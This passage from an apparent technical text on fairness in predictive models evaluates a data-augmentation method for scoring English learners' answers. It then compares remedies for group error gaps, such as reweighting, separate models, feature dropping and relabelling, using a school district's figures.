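| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
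| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

Without added answers, the model widened the human gap by 3.4% to 9.0%. BRIDGE reduced amplification on four of the five questions and slightly increased it on the other. Average accuracy changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The reductions were statistically significant for questions 1 and 5. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points for BRIDGE, so its advantage over real answers is uncertain. Copies added as many top scores as BRIDGE did but hardly changed the average, which suggests the variety of the new answers matters more than their number.

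The paper takes the result for question 1 to mean that the model no longer under-predicts high-scoring English learners. The measure can't establish this, because undeserved top scores would also lower it, and the paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately. The method also assumes that an answer's content can be separated from its language, which may fail when the test assesses writing.

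### Matching the remedy to the cause

The school district's estimates show why an analyst should judge a remedy by its effect on each group. The next table lists the results of three changes to the training data, calculated with the same formulas as before.

| Change | Pooled, group 1 | Pooled, group 2 | Pooled gap | Separate gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.428 | 0.225 | 0.184 | 1.2 |
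| Half the label noise in group 2 | 0.188 | 0.399 | 0.211 | 0.051 | 4.1 |
| Twice as many pupils in both groups | 0.176 | 0.362 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 2.3 |
| 200 more pupils from group 2 | 0.302 | 0.217 | 0.085 | 0.041 | 2.1 |

The first two changes reduce both groups' errors and the pooled gap, but the ratio still rises because the separate-model gap falls faster. The third change also narrows the gap, but it raises group 1's error by half and makes it the higher of the two, because the new pupils pull the shared weights toward group 2. The district can prevent this by counting each pupil in group 2 half as much, which preserves the group's original influence while still reducing random error. Both groups' errors would then fall slightly.

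None of these changes removes the main cause of the gap, which is the difference in true weights. The following table compares the remedies by the cause each one addresses.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Evidence | Who may do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-specific terms or models | Different true weights | Theory, synthetic data and a few image experiments | A small group, if its own data are too noisy |
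| Reweighting | Too little influence on the shared weights | Theory and mixed results on images | The group that loses influence |
| Dropping features | Weights that a group has too few examples to learn | Ridge calculations and uneven results on images | People for whom the feature is informative |
| Tuning the penalty | Overfitting | Ridge theory and simulations | A minority, if average error determines the choice |
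| Better labels | Errors in recorded outcomes | Theory and health records checked against blood tests | Usually nobody, but checking has costs |
| More data | Random error in the weights | Theory, simulations and added exam answers | The other group, if the shared weights move |

Separate models would lower the district's errors to 0.081 and 0.265. If the groups' true weights differ only on three known features, the district could lower the errors further, to about 0.05 and 0.11, by giving each group its own weights on those three and sharing the other 27. But choosing the three features from the same data would make the benefit look larger than it is. Coupled classifiers don't require choosing features, but like the other group-specific models they need each pupil's group at prediction time.

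Reweighting needs group membership only during training. With unlimited data, the different true weights of the district's groups cause errors of 0.15 in group 1 and 0.30 in group 2. Reweighting can bring both errors to about 0.21, which improves the result for group 2 but worsens it for group 1.

Unequal variance alone is a poor reason to drop a feature. If a feature's true weight is 0.3 in both groups, deleting it adds 0.09 to group 1's error and 0.18 to group 2's, because the feature's variance is twice as large in group 2. Dividing each group's features by that group's standard deviation makes the variances equal, but it also makes group 2's correct weights about 41% larger, so groups that had the same true weights no longer do. Deletion makes more sense when a group has too few examples to learn a feature's weight, as with the features that varied only in the minority.

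The penalty can only slightly reduce the pooled gap in this district, because label noise accounts for only 0.049 of it. The penalty matters more when the number of features is close to the number of examples. In that case, the analyst should check each group's validation error for every candidate penalty, because the larger group mostly determines which penalty has the lowest average error.

Better labels help most when the errors run in one direction. A district that suspects its examiners of marking one group too harshly would need to re-mark a random sample of papers from both groups, without showing the examiners which group each pupil belongs to. It could then estimate the error in each group's marks and correct for it in training. Re-marking only the papers with unexpectedly low scores would find some mistakes, but miss marks that were too generous and introduce a new bias.
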